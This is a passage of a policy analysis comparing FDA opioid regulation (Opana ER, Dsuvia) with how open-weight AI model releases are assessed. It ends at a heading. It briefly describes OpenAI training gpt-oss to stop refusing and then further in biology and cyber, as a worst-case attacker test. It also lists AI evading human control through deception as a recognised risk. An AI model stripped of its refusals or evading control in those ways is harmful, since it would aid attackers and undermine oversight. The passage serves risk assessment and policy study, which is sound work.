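The FDA usually weighs a drug's benefits and harms in the same people. For example, patients who took natalizumab got both protection against disability and a risk of brain infection. Opioid painkillers also harm people who never had a prescription, such as a child who swallows a parent's tablets or someone who buys them on the street.

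The FDA had protected third parties before. In 2009 it learned that children were falling ill after touching skin that an adult had treated with testosterone gel. It required a boxed warning and a REMS, the first REMS designed only to protect someone other than the patient. Patients could prevent that harm by following better instructions, but instructions do little when somebody steals or sells a drug.

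The National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) found that the FDA had generally reviewed opioids "through the same lens used for other drugs". The main trial of one long-acting hydrocodone product, for example, compared it with a placebo in people with lower back pain. Such a trial can measure pain relief but not how many tablets will reach people outside the trial. As reports of OxyContin misuse grew, the FDA and the drug's manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, responded in 2001 with a boxed warning, education for doctors and closer surveillance, none of which appeared to reduce overdoses much.

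In 2016 the FDA committed to reassessing its approach to opioids so that it would count the risks to people who obtain them without a prescription. It asked the National Academies for advice on how to balance those risks against patients' need for pain relief. Before the advice arrived, the agency had to make such a judgment about a drug already on sale.

### Opana ER

The FDA approved Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone, in 2006 for people who needed pain relief around the clock. Some people crushed and snorted it, so its manufacturer, Endo, designed a harder tablet that turned to gel when wet. The FDA approved the new version in December 2011, but found the evidence too weak to let Endo describe it as abuse-deterrent on the label.

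Endo then asked the FDA to declare that the company had withdrawn the original tablet for safety reasons, a finding that would have forced generic copies off the market. The agency refused in 2013 because it lacked the data to conclude that people were more likely to abuse the original (Fields, 2017, *Regulatory History of Opana ER*).

The reformulated tablet made snorting less attractive. In the main study, 38 recreational opioid users rated how much they liked each powder they snorted from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The reformulated tablet averaged 70, pure oxymorphone 88 and an inactive powder 50. But the study did not test injection, which is more dangerous.

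James Tolliver, an FDA pharmacologist whose slides accompany Fields's history, concluded in 2017 that the evidence might have predicted a shift to injection. The body absorbs only about 10% of oxymorphone taken by mouth, so people seeking a high had a reason to look for another route once snorting became harder. Laboratory tests showed that they could still inject the new tablet. The FDA ran its own tests in summer 2016, more than four years after the tablet went on sale. Endo's 2010 application had included a laboratory comparison in which more of the drug could be drawn into a syringe from the new tablet than from the old one, but it covered only one set of conditions.

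*CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER* (Brooks, 2017) lists a cluster of a serious blood disorder in Tennessee in 2012 and an HIV outbreak in Indiana in 2015. The Rheumatologist reports 15 cases in the Tennessee cluster, all among people who had recently injected the reformulated tablet. The blood disorder is better evidence against the reformulation than the HIV outbreak, because HIV spreads through shared needles whatever drug people inject.

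Making a drug safer to take by one route can increase the total harm. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people snort a drug and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious harm in a year, so one such harm is expected. After a new tablet is introduced, 600 of them stop using the drug, 100 switch to injecting it, and 300 continue to snort it. If injection is 20 times as dangerous as snorting, the expected number of harms rises to 2.3. The new tablet reduces harm only if injection is less than seven times as dangerous.

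People disagreed about whether the reformulation had caused the shift. Scrip (2017), a trade publication, reports that FDA epidemiologist Jana McAninch found the data compelling. Endo replied that injection had risen in Tennessee and then stabilised, and was stable or falling in other states. According to Fox News, FDA staff had noted in a review that the rise in injection began before the new tablet went on sale, and that abuse rates for generic oxymorphone were similarly high.

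In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of reformulated Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* reports that some of them wanted the drug off the market, while others thought a strict REMS would be enough. In June the FDA (2017) asked the manufacturer, Endo, to withdraw the drug, the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed and stopped shipping the drug after 1 September, according to the Pink Sheet's *Opana ER*.

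The drug still relieved pain in patients who swallowed it as directed, but the FDA decided that harm to people who injected it outweighed that benefit. This was a bigger departure from the agency's usual practice than adding a warning. The case for withdrawal was good, since other long-acting opioids were available to these patients and the blood disorder was a specific danger. But generic copies of the original tablet were still on sale, and the FDA had not found them safer overall. The withdrawal would reduce total harm only if people who had injected the new tablet did not switch to something as harmful, and nobody could know that in advance.

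### The National Academies' framework

The National Academies' committee published its advice a month after the FDA's request. It thought the agency's benefit-risk table was well designed for patients and could be extended to the public. The committee proposed three steps for opioids:

1. Identify all the relevant outcomes, including effects on families, illegal markets and the use of other opioids.
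2. Quantify them as far as possible, using sources such as prescription records, online forums and surveys of people in addiction treatment.
3. Compare them using a common measure where feasible, such as quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length and quality of life.

The added rows of the table would cover untreated pain, diversion and addiction, overdose, and infections spread by injection. Diversion means that a drug leaves the legal supply and reaches people it was not prescribed for.

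The committee departed from ordinary drug review mainly by considering the whole opioid market. In its example, a new opioid that would cause 500 overdose deaths a year might still deserve approval if it prevented 5,000 deaths from other opioids. Refusing to approve an opioid, or withdrawing one, could also lead some users to switch to heroin.

This is the right calculation, but its inputs are very uncertain. After five years of sales, experts still could not agree how much one reformulation had changed the way people took Opana ER. Predicting how a drug not yet on the market would change the use of every other opioid is much harder. The committee suggested developing a mathematical model of the whole system, which it expected to take several years to build and test, and urged the FDA to use its best estimates in the meantime.

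An earlier dispute shows why untreated pain belongs in the calculation. In 1999 a doctor petitioned for tighter legal controls on hydrocodone combination painkillers. In 2008 the FDA advised against the controls, partly because patients might lose adequate pain relief or doctors might switch them to oxycodone. It changed its advice in 2013, after its advisers voted 19–10 for the controls, which took effect the next year. Early studies found that prescribing fell substantially, but the committee could not tell whether people's health had improved.

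### The 2018 law and Dsuvia

The committee argued that the FDA already had legal authority to consider harm to the public. Congress removed much of the doubt about this in October 2018 with the SUPPORT Act, a law on the opioid crisis. Section 3001 confirms that the agency may include the risks of misuse and abuse of a controlled substance in its benefit-risk assessments, both when approving a drug and when considering its withdrawal. This protects the FDA against the objection that it lacks authority to consider such risks, but the word "may" means it does not have to give them any particular weight.

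A few days later, on 2 November, the FDA approved Dsuvia, a tiny tablet of the opioid sufentanil that dissolves under the tongue. Sufentanil is roughly five to ten times as potent as fentanyl. The tablet was meant for short-term severe pain in patients under medical supervision, including those who could not swallow pills and had no intravenous line. The US military had supported its development to treat wounded soldiers.

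In the main trial, which involved 161 people recovering from abdominal surgery, the tablet relieved pain better than a placebo. The FDA had nevertheless refused approval in 2017. It wanted more safety data at the maximum dose and better instructions to stop staff from dropping tablets, which could harm anyone who picked one up. The manufacturer, AcelRx, halved the maximum daily dose and revised the instructions, and in October 2018 the agency's advisers voted 10 to 3 for approval.

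The FDA attached a REMS that allowed only certified hospitals, surgical centres and similar settings to use Dsuvia, and barred pharmacies from dispensing it for use at home. This addressed leftover tablets in the home, one of the main ways that opioids reach people without prescriptions. It could not rule out theft by medical staff.

Raeford Brown, an anaesthesiologist who chaired the advisory panel but missed the vote, joined the consumer group Public Citizen in urging the FDA to reject the drug. They argued that such a potent and easily hidden tablet would be diverted, and that it offered no benefit hospitals could not get from existing opioids. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner, answered that the restrictions were tight and that the tablet met a need on the battlefield. He acknowledged the question of whether the country needed another powerful opioid, and said the agency should have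 a clearer framework for answering it.

Nobody had evidence of how often people would misuse Dsuvia, because it had never been on sale. Both sides extrapolated from the injectable sufentanil that hospitals already used. The restrictions made large-scale diversion much less likely than with Opana ER, so the approval was defensible. But the critics were right that the benefit over existing drugs was modest and that the placebo trial did not measure it.

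### The 2019 draft guidance

*Opioid Analgesic Drugs*, draft guidance the FDA issued in June 2019, set out a clearer framework. It keeps the agency's usual table but expands the risk row to cover misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose in patients and others. Under the guidance, companies should supply evidence on how people misuse similar drugs, drawn from surveys, emergency departments, poison control centres, social media and law enforcement. For abuse-deterrent drugs, the FDA will consider whether the design might push people toward more dangerous ways of taking the drug, as happened with Opana ER.

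The draft does not settle the argument over Dsuvia. The FDA compares a new opioid's effect on public health with that of painkillers already on sale, but notes that the law does not require a new drug to be better than existing treatments. An opioid about as easy to misuse as its competitors could therefore pass, even though those competitors cause many deaths. That may be reasonable if the new drug replaces them, but if it leads doctors to prescribe more opioids overall, the comparison will understate the harm.

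Public Citizen's *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry* called the draft "woefully inadequate", mainly because it lists general factors that the FDA will consider but does not tell companies which data to collect. The criticism is largely fair. The draft includes many good questions and names sources of data, but it sets no minimum evidence requirement and does not explain how reviewers should weigh a patient's pain relief against another person's overdose. It also lacks the common measure that the National Academies wanted.

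### How well the safeguards worked

One of the two main safeguards the FDA has relied on for take-home opioids is the class-wide REMS, introduced in 2012 for long-acting opioids and extended to immediate-release ones in September 2018. Manufacturers must pay for training, but doctors do not have to take it. By 2017 the National Academies had found little evidence that the programme affected prescribing or reduced harm. The FDA (2026) updated the training outline in March 2026, so education remains central.

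Stricter programmes for other drugs have had mixed results. The programme for eltrombopag, which treats a blood condition, required regular monitoring and a signed acknowledgement of the risks, and one rigorous study found that it reduced unapproved uses. Many patients taking bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, did not get the required liver tests. Even perfect training would reach only prescribers, who might then prescribe fewer tablets and so leave fewer for others to take. It cannot influence someone who buys pills from a dealer.

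The other safeguard is abuse-deterrent design. Opana ER shows that it can discourage one form of abuse without making the drug safer overall. Making a tablet hard to crush also does not stop people from swallowing too many. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA Strategy On Abuse-Deterrent Opioids Needs Rethinking, Panelists Say* reports that some advisers who considered Opana ER wanted the FDA to prioritize deterring injection over deterring other routes of abuse.

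The case seems to have changed the FDA's thinking on new formulations, judging by a Pink Sheet headline on its review of Remoxy, another long-acting opioid. Remoxy's developer complained that the FDA was "once again moving goalposts". Companies have a legitimate interest in stable rules, but a regulator that has just seen a design backfire has good reason to ask for different tests.

### Tools made for patients

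Even critics who accept that the FDA has the authority to protect third parties can doubt that it has the means. The trials it reviews enrol patients, drug labels are written for doctors and patients, and a REMS places legal duties on manufacturers. The people most at risk from diverted opioids fall outside all three. The National Academies acknowledged that the FDA's usual research tools cannot identify or measure many of the relevant outcomes, and that the data may never be complete because most opioid misuse is illegal.

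Surveillance after approval detects only some of the harm to people who are not patients. Purdue Pharma developed one of the main systems, which draws on people entering addiction treatment, poison control calls, and reports from experts and police. These sources can reveal a change in how people take a drug, but they miss many people who never seek help, and they detect a problem only after it has begun.

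The FDA's reply is that its existing powers are flexible enough. It had forced high-dose prescription acetaminophen off the market by 2014, partly because of accidental overdoses, and it removed Opana ER before the 2018 law. In its answer to the National Academies, the FDA cited the draft opioid guidance as a way to bring public health considerations into drug development. *Federal Regulators Address Opioid Crisis* (2017) recounts that Gottlieb and Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, wrote in 2017 that the agency was still working out which tools best suited opioids.

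The FDA's opioid decisions are a better precedent for a regulator's authority to act than for the evidence it needs. Withdrawal is a powerful measure, but the FDA requested it for Opana ER only after outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C linked to injecting the drug. The agency can restrict distribution from the time of approval, as it did with Dsuvia, but it could not confine every opioid to hospitals without depriving many people of pain relief at home.

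Even the studies that the FDA has required since approval mostly concern patients. In 2014 it told makers of long-acting opioids to carry out a clinical trial of whether long-term use increases sensitivity to pain, and ten observational studies of misuse, addiction, overdose and death. Two required studies eventually gave the FDA new figures on these harms in people prescribed opioids long term, and in July 2025 it used them to order changes to the labels of all opioid painkillers. The changes also strengthened the warning about combining opioids with other drugs that slow the nervous system. They may help people who are not patients indirectly, by persuading doctors to prescribe less.

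Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA* (2026), an article in a Public Citizen newsletter, called the new labels an improvement but weaker than they should have been, and complained in January 2026 that they were still not fully in place. The opioid framework has taken longer. The FDA finalised its general benefit-risk guidance in 2023, but its opioid guidance was still a draft in May 2026, seven years after it first appeared, according to the agency's web listing, FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026).

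The FDA is also trying to encourage alternatives to opioids. The section of the SUPPORT Act that confirmed its authority over misuse also required it to issue or update guidance on developing non-addictive painkillers. The agency responded with a draft, *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Acute Pain*, and issued another on non-opioid drugs for chronic pain in September 2025. If these drugs succeed, the FDA could refuse a risky opioid without leaving as many patients in pain.

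## How open-weight releases are weighed today

In the United States, a company needs FDA approval to sell a painkiller but can publish an AI model's weights without anyone's approval. If anyone weighs the benefits and risks of publishing, it is the developer. The best-developed method for doing so is marginal-risk analysis, which Kapoor and colleagues set out in their 2024 paper on open models.

### The method, step by step

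The method has six steps and covers one kind of misuse at a time. A simple example is phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies who would misuse the model and how. Here, criminals use it to write convincing emails to a company's staff.
2. Assess the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails by hand, and closed chatbots can help them.
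3. Assess the existing defences. Spam filters and login checks work whether a person or a model wrote the email.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The analyst compares the cost and success of scams that use the open model with those that use other tools.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Email providers might be able to update their filters within weeks.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. If the conclusion depends on filters keeping up, a reader who doubts this can see where to disagree.

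The third and fifth steps separate what a model can do from the harm that follows. A model that writes much better phishing emails adds little risk if filters stop most of them. The method has no step for benefits, and it does not combine the results for different threats.

### The NTIA report and its fate

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, applied the same idea to benefits. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked for advice on "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. After reading 332 public comments, the agency published NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a benefit or risk as marginal only under three conditions:

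- The effect differs in size between models with open weights and similar models with closed ones.
- The effect is greater than that of other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models.
- The effect comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

A restriction cannot recall a published model, so the third condition makes sense, but it is the hardest to test because most research concerns models that have already been released. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models.

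The agency could not say whether open weights brought more marginal benefit than risk, overall or in particular areas such as cybersecurity. It advised the government to monitor them without restricting them for the time being. For each risk, officials would choose warning indicators, thresholds and possible responses, and would consider intervening when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. They would track, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.

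When evidence is missing, the FDA keeps a drug off the market, whereas NTIA would let a developer publish model weights. NTIA reasoned that a ban would also stop people from learning about the models. That is a good reason as long as officials have enough time to act, but NTIA itself thought the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models. The policy still matched NTIA's advice to allow open releases, but the order behind its advice to monitor them was gone. A year later, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article on research by the analyst firm RedMonk, White House officials reacted to the Chinese model Kimi K3 by accusing Chinese firms of improperly training on the outputs of other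 companies' models. They hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Those complaints were about copying and national origin, which a marginal-risk analysis of misuse does not address.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can retrain a published model, so tests of how reliably it refuses dangerous requests describe only the original version. Other developers had often relied on such tests to estimate the risk of a release. The OpenAI team instead trained the larger model to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions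 of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

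Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal tests, by one point. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

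OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, and their results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Testing what an attacker could make of the model is much better than counting refusals, but the comparisons are biased in both directions. The team did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so those models were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss probably added less risk than the comparison shows. The biology comparison with o3 has the opposite bias because it used an internal version that does not refuse, as an upper limit on what attackers could get by tricking the public version or splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards stop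 some attackers, publishing gpt-oss gives them more than the comparison shows.

The study also covers only part of the six-step method. It specifies a threat, compares the model with existing ones and states its uncertainties, but it leaves defences to OpenAI's wider decision process and does not assess benefits. Omitting benefits is defensible if the added risk really is close to zero, because almost any benefit would then outweigh it. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, so developers should also consider total risk. They thought even small open models might eventually reach High.

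### How benefits enter the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published a method for the whole release decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only open models near the frontier of capability. Its six stages are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the process.

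Tse and colleagues begin with four groups of benefits: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader distribution of power over AI. They add that this list is not enough to decide whether a developer should publish a particular model. They discuss benefits again in two later places.

The first is the threshold stage. Three factors set the level of exposure: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. A fourth, society's resilience, sets how much exposure is tolerable. Open weights can raise resilience by helping defenders, which can make a release more acceptable. A model's benefit to speakers of a neglected language doesn't count at this stage, because it does nothing to prevent an attack.

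The second is the evaluation stage, where developers sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after malicious retraining | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards | Restrict or stage the release |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release |

No zone includes a benefit test, but the accompanying advice is that developers should weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit. Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model because some developers tolerate more risk than others. They provide no scale for comparing risk with benefit and no standard of evidence for the benefit.

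In practice, benefits mainly affect which kind of restricted release a developer chooses in the yellow zone. The NSABB's 2012 procedure is a precedent for ignoring benefits in the red zone, since it also told members to stop the assessment if a paper was dangerous enough. But the yellow zone differs from FDA drug review, where a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. The FDA's reviewers accepted the risk of brain infection from natalizumab because the drug worked well against a serious disease, and they would not have accepted that risk in a hay fever drug.

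The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, more users then got access through an API, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This allowed time to find problems. But the account relies on a statement by Z.AI, and Tse and colleagues do not report what the tests found or how the company weighed the benefits.

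### What developers published in 2026

Most developers in China, the source of nearly all the strongest open models, publish much less about safety testing than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found safety results for 31 of them, nine of which had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. Companies may have run tests privately, and the review gives no comparable figures for American developers.

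A delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is not good evidence of a careful review. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. RedMonk found that these gaps were growing across the industry, but increasingly for commercial reasons, @IT reports.

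In October, Moonshot gave a clearer account of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it had removed cyber-related material from the training data to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

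K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor on the test. It could therefore raise the capability of models that anyone can download without advancing the overall frontier, since stronger closed models exist. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software. But the test measures finding flaws as well as exploiting them, so the 9.5-point drop, which Moonshot presented only as a reduction in risk, probably also reflects some loss of usefulness to defenders.

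DeepSeek published a general policy on 3 December 2026. It sorts each model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describe the tiers:

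- A model weaker than the strongest existing open model may go ahead after passing the applicable safety tests.
- A model that matches or beats the strongest open model, but not the closed frontier, needs further risk analysis, safeguards and approval from the company's ethics committee.
- A model at the frontier also needs documented evidence that it is safely below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek tests these models without the safeguards that protect its own website, because people who download the weights will not have those safeguards. 刘 reports that the company values open weights for research, innovation, transparency and defence. Both articles describe the tiers as depending only on risk.

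### Deaths and dollars on one scale

A rare attempt to put both sides in the same units is the 2025 forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, whose author guessed that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill 100,000 people a year in expectation. The author values each death at $1 million to $10 million, to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic:

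100,000 deaths × $1 million to $10 million = $100 billion to $1 trillion a year

That is roughly 0.1% to 1% of world output. To break even, open weights would have to raise output by that much compared with offering the same models only through an API. The author doubts that they would, and concludes that such releases do net harm if they have no effect on larger dangers.

The comparison has the right baseline, but its inputs are guesses. The author puts the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, but exactly 0.1% would account for only 30,000 of the 100,000 deaths. One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another noted that a contest run by security expert Bruce Schneier had produced many ideas for cheap terrorist attacks that nobody has carried out, which suggests that few people want to kill as many as possible. The author agreed but thought a handful of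 slightly competent attempts would be enough for probabilities this small.

If the toll were 10,000 deaths a year, open weights would need to add only 0.01% to 0.1% to world output to offset the harm, and a modest productivity gain might be enough. Better checks on synthetic DNA orders could matter just as much. The author thinks they could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

The author's overall view depends on a much larger estimate of expected deaths. The post puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at about 30%, and expected deaths from that and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A toll of 100,000 is one part in 16,000 of that. If open models helped safety researchers reduce the larger danger by more than that fraction for each year they were available, the benefit would exceed the deaths. But if the models increased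 the danger by the same fraction, the harm would double, and the author acknowledges that they may also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, publishing only small models would preserve most of the research benefit.

### Three baselines

Gryphon, the FDA and AI developers all compare something new with something that already exists, but the comparisons work differently.

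| | Pathogen experiments | Drugs | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Natural strains | Current treatments | Existing models, open and closed |
| Compared with it | Risk | Benefit and risk | Mostly risk |
| Evidence of benefit | Interviews, literature, a check for safer substitutes | Clinical trials | Lists of uses |

Comparing a new model with existing ones has the same advantage as Gryphon's ratios. The deaths that a release adds each year are roughly

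(attempted attacks) × (increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds) × (deaths if it succeeds)

Nobody knows the first and third terms. If the new model barely changes the second, the added deaths from existing attackers are small whatever the other two are, so OpenAI could reach a conclusion about gpt-oss without estimating how many terrorists there are. But if the change is not small, the comparison cannot show whether the release would cause ten deaths or a million. It also leaves out any new attackers the model attracts.

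The baselines also move in different directions. Better treatments make the FDA stricter about the next drug, whereas better open models make the next release easier to justify. Under DeepSeek's policy, a stronger open model from any company raises the level below which DeepSeek can publish without committee approval. Gryphon had a similar problem when it treated published methods as a risk already incurred. Natural strains are a steadier baseline because publishing a paper doesn't change them.

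A developer could correct for this by also comparing each model with the open models available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, so that the total increase stays visible. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of cumulative trends but do not suggest a fixed reference point.

A release also brings less benefit when similar open models are already available. OpenAI found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. If the same was true of ordinary tasks, most users could have downloaded one of the others instead. The remaining benefit would come from things like more competition, or from customers who avoid Chinese models. NTIA's definition makes allowance for existing models when weighing both benefits and risks, but developers mostly do so only for risks.

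### Why risk is tested and benefit only listed

The law requires a drug company to prove that its product works, but it doesn't require this of AI developers. Developers also have private reasons to publish model weights, and these are little evidence of a public benefit. According to @IT, RedMonk notes that Nvidia's open models help sell its hardware and that Alibaba's draw customers to its cloud services.

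Measuring the benefit is also difficult because the developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. Usage figures help only a little. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. This shows that customers find the models worth using, but they reach them through hosted services, and many could do so even if the developers kept the weights private.

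The best evidence of a specific benefit from open weights comes from emergencies. Hugging Face, for example, used Z.AI's GLM when closed models refused to help it respond to an attack on its servers. In a July 2026 letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. But closed providers could supply much of this benefit by giving vetted defenders less restricted models. The value of open weights therefore depends partly on how closed providers behave, which can change within months.

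The contrast between tested risks and untested benefits is also smaller than it looks, because the risk tests measure harm only indirectly. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for the steps that limit an attacker, so a high score is evidence of what a model can do, not of how many deaths it would cause. Developers could test benefits indirectly too, for example by comparing how many flaws a hospital's security team finds with a downloaded model and with a hosted one.

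A developer could also check whether a safer substitute would provide each claimed benefit, as Gryphon did, without assigning dollar values. Some research on a model's internals requires the weights, but a developer could share them only with vetted researchers. A hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere needs its own copy of a capable model, though perhaps not the newest. Spreading control of AI beyond a few companies probably does require publishing the weights.

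## What triggers a review: pathogen experiments and AI models

Few developers could assess the benefits and risks of every model in this much detail, and most models do not need it. Both fields therefore need a trigger, a definition or threshold that decides which experiments or models somebody must review. Triggers take three main forms:

- A list names agents or products, such as the 15 pathogens and toxins in the 2012 US policy on dual-use research.
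- An outcome definition names dangerous results, such as a virus that spreads more easily.
- A proxy is a measurable input that tends to go with danger, such as the computing power a developer uses to train an AI model.

A researcher can check a list in seconds, but a list leaves out anything the people who wrote it didn't know about. An outcome definition can cover an unknown virus, but somebody has to judge which results are likely. A proxy gives a clear answer in advance, but it works only as long as the measured quantity rises with the danger.

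For pathogens, the US government has relied on lists and outcome definitions.

| Policy | What brings research into scope | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | One of 15 agents and one of seven effects | List and outcome |
| 2014 funding pause | Flu, SARS or MERS viruses likely to become more harmful or transmissible in mammals | List and outcome |
| 2017 P3CO framework | An enhanced pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Outcome |
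| 2024 policy, category 1 (never in force) | Listed agents and one of nine types of experiment | List and outcome |
| 2024 policy, category 2 (never in force) | A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Outcome |
| 2026 funding ban | Any agent, one of seven outcomes and possible serious harm to society | Outcome |

The United States Government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. That description fits the older dual-use policies, but P3CO, which the 2026 policy also replaced, had no list of pathogens either.

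None of these policies uses a proxy for pandemic potential, probably because biologists have no number before an experiment that tracks it. NIH came closest when it told the Wuhan-related project to stop if a hybrid virus outgrew its parent by a set amount, but the researchers could measure growth only after making the virus. AI developers, by contrast, know roughly how much computing a training run will take before they start it.

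### Four triggers for AI models

The Biden administration's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the executive order that led to NTIA's report on open weights, defined a "dual-use foundation model" using both a proxy for risk and the risk itself. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

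Officials had no agreed test for these abilities, so the order set interim thresholds based on computing power. Companies had to report their safety tests and security measures for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies did not need permission to release a model above the threshold. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

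The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These include models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main US threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its training data.

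The capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it. As developers use more computing power, more models will exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the law's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, so releasing a model openly does not remove it from that category.

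Developers' own policies mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for example, is defined by outcome, as P3CO's criteria are, but the company can apply it to a finished model. DeepSeek instead compares each model with the strongest existing open and closed models. In either case, the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and can change the threshold or the test.

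President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created another capability trigger. It required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

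The order does not specify the threshold. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August but not released it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that secrecy has one clear advantage, since adversaries who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect. But small companies and outside researchers cannot find out where the threshold is, or whether officials apply it consistently. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes keeping the tests classified and publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or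 capability, that shows developers whether to expect a review. Export controls already work this way, with public limits on features such as the length of encryption keys. This would solve most of the predictability problem without revealing the tests.

### The exemption for open models

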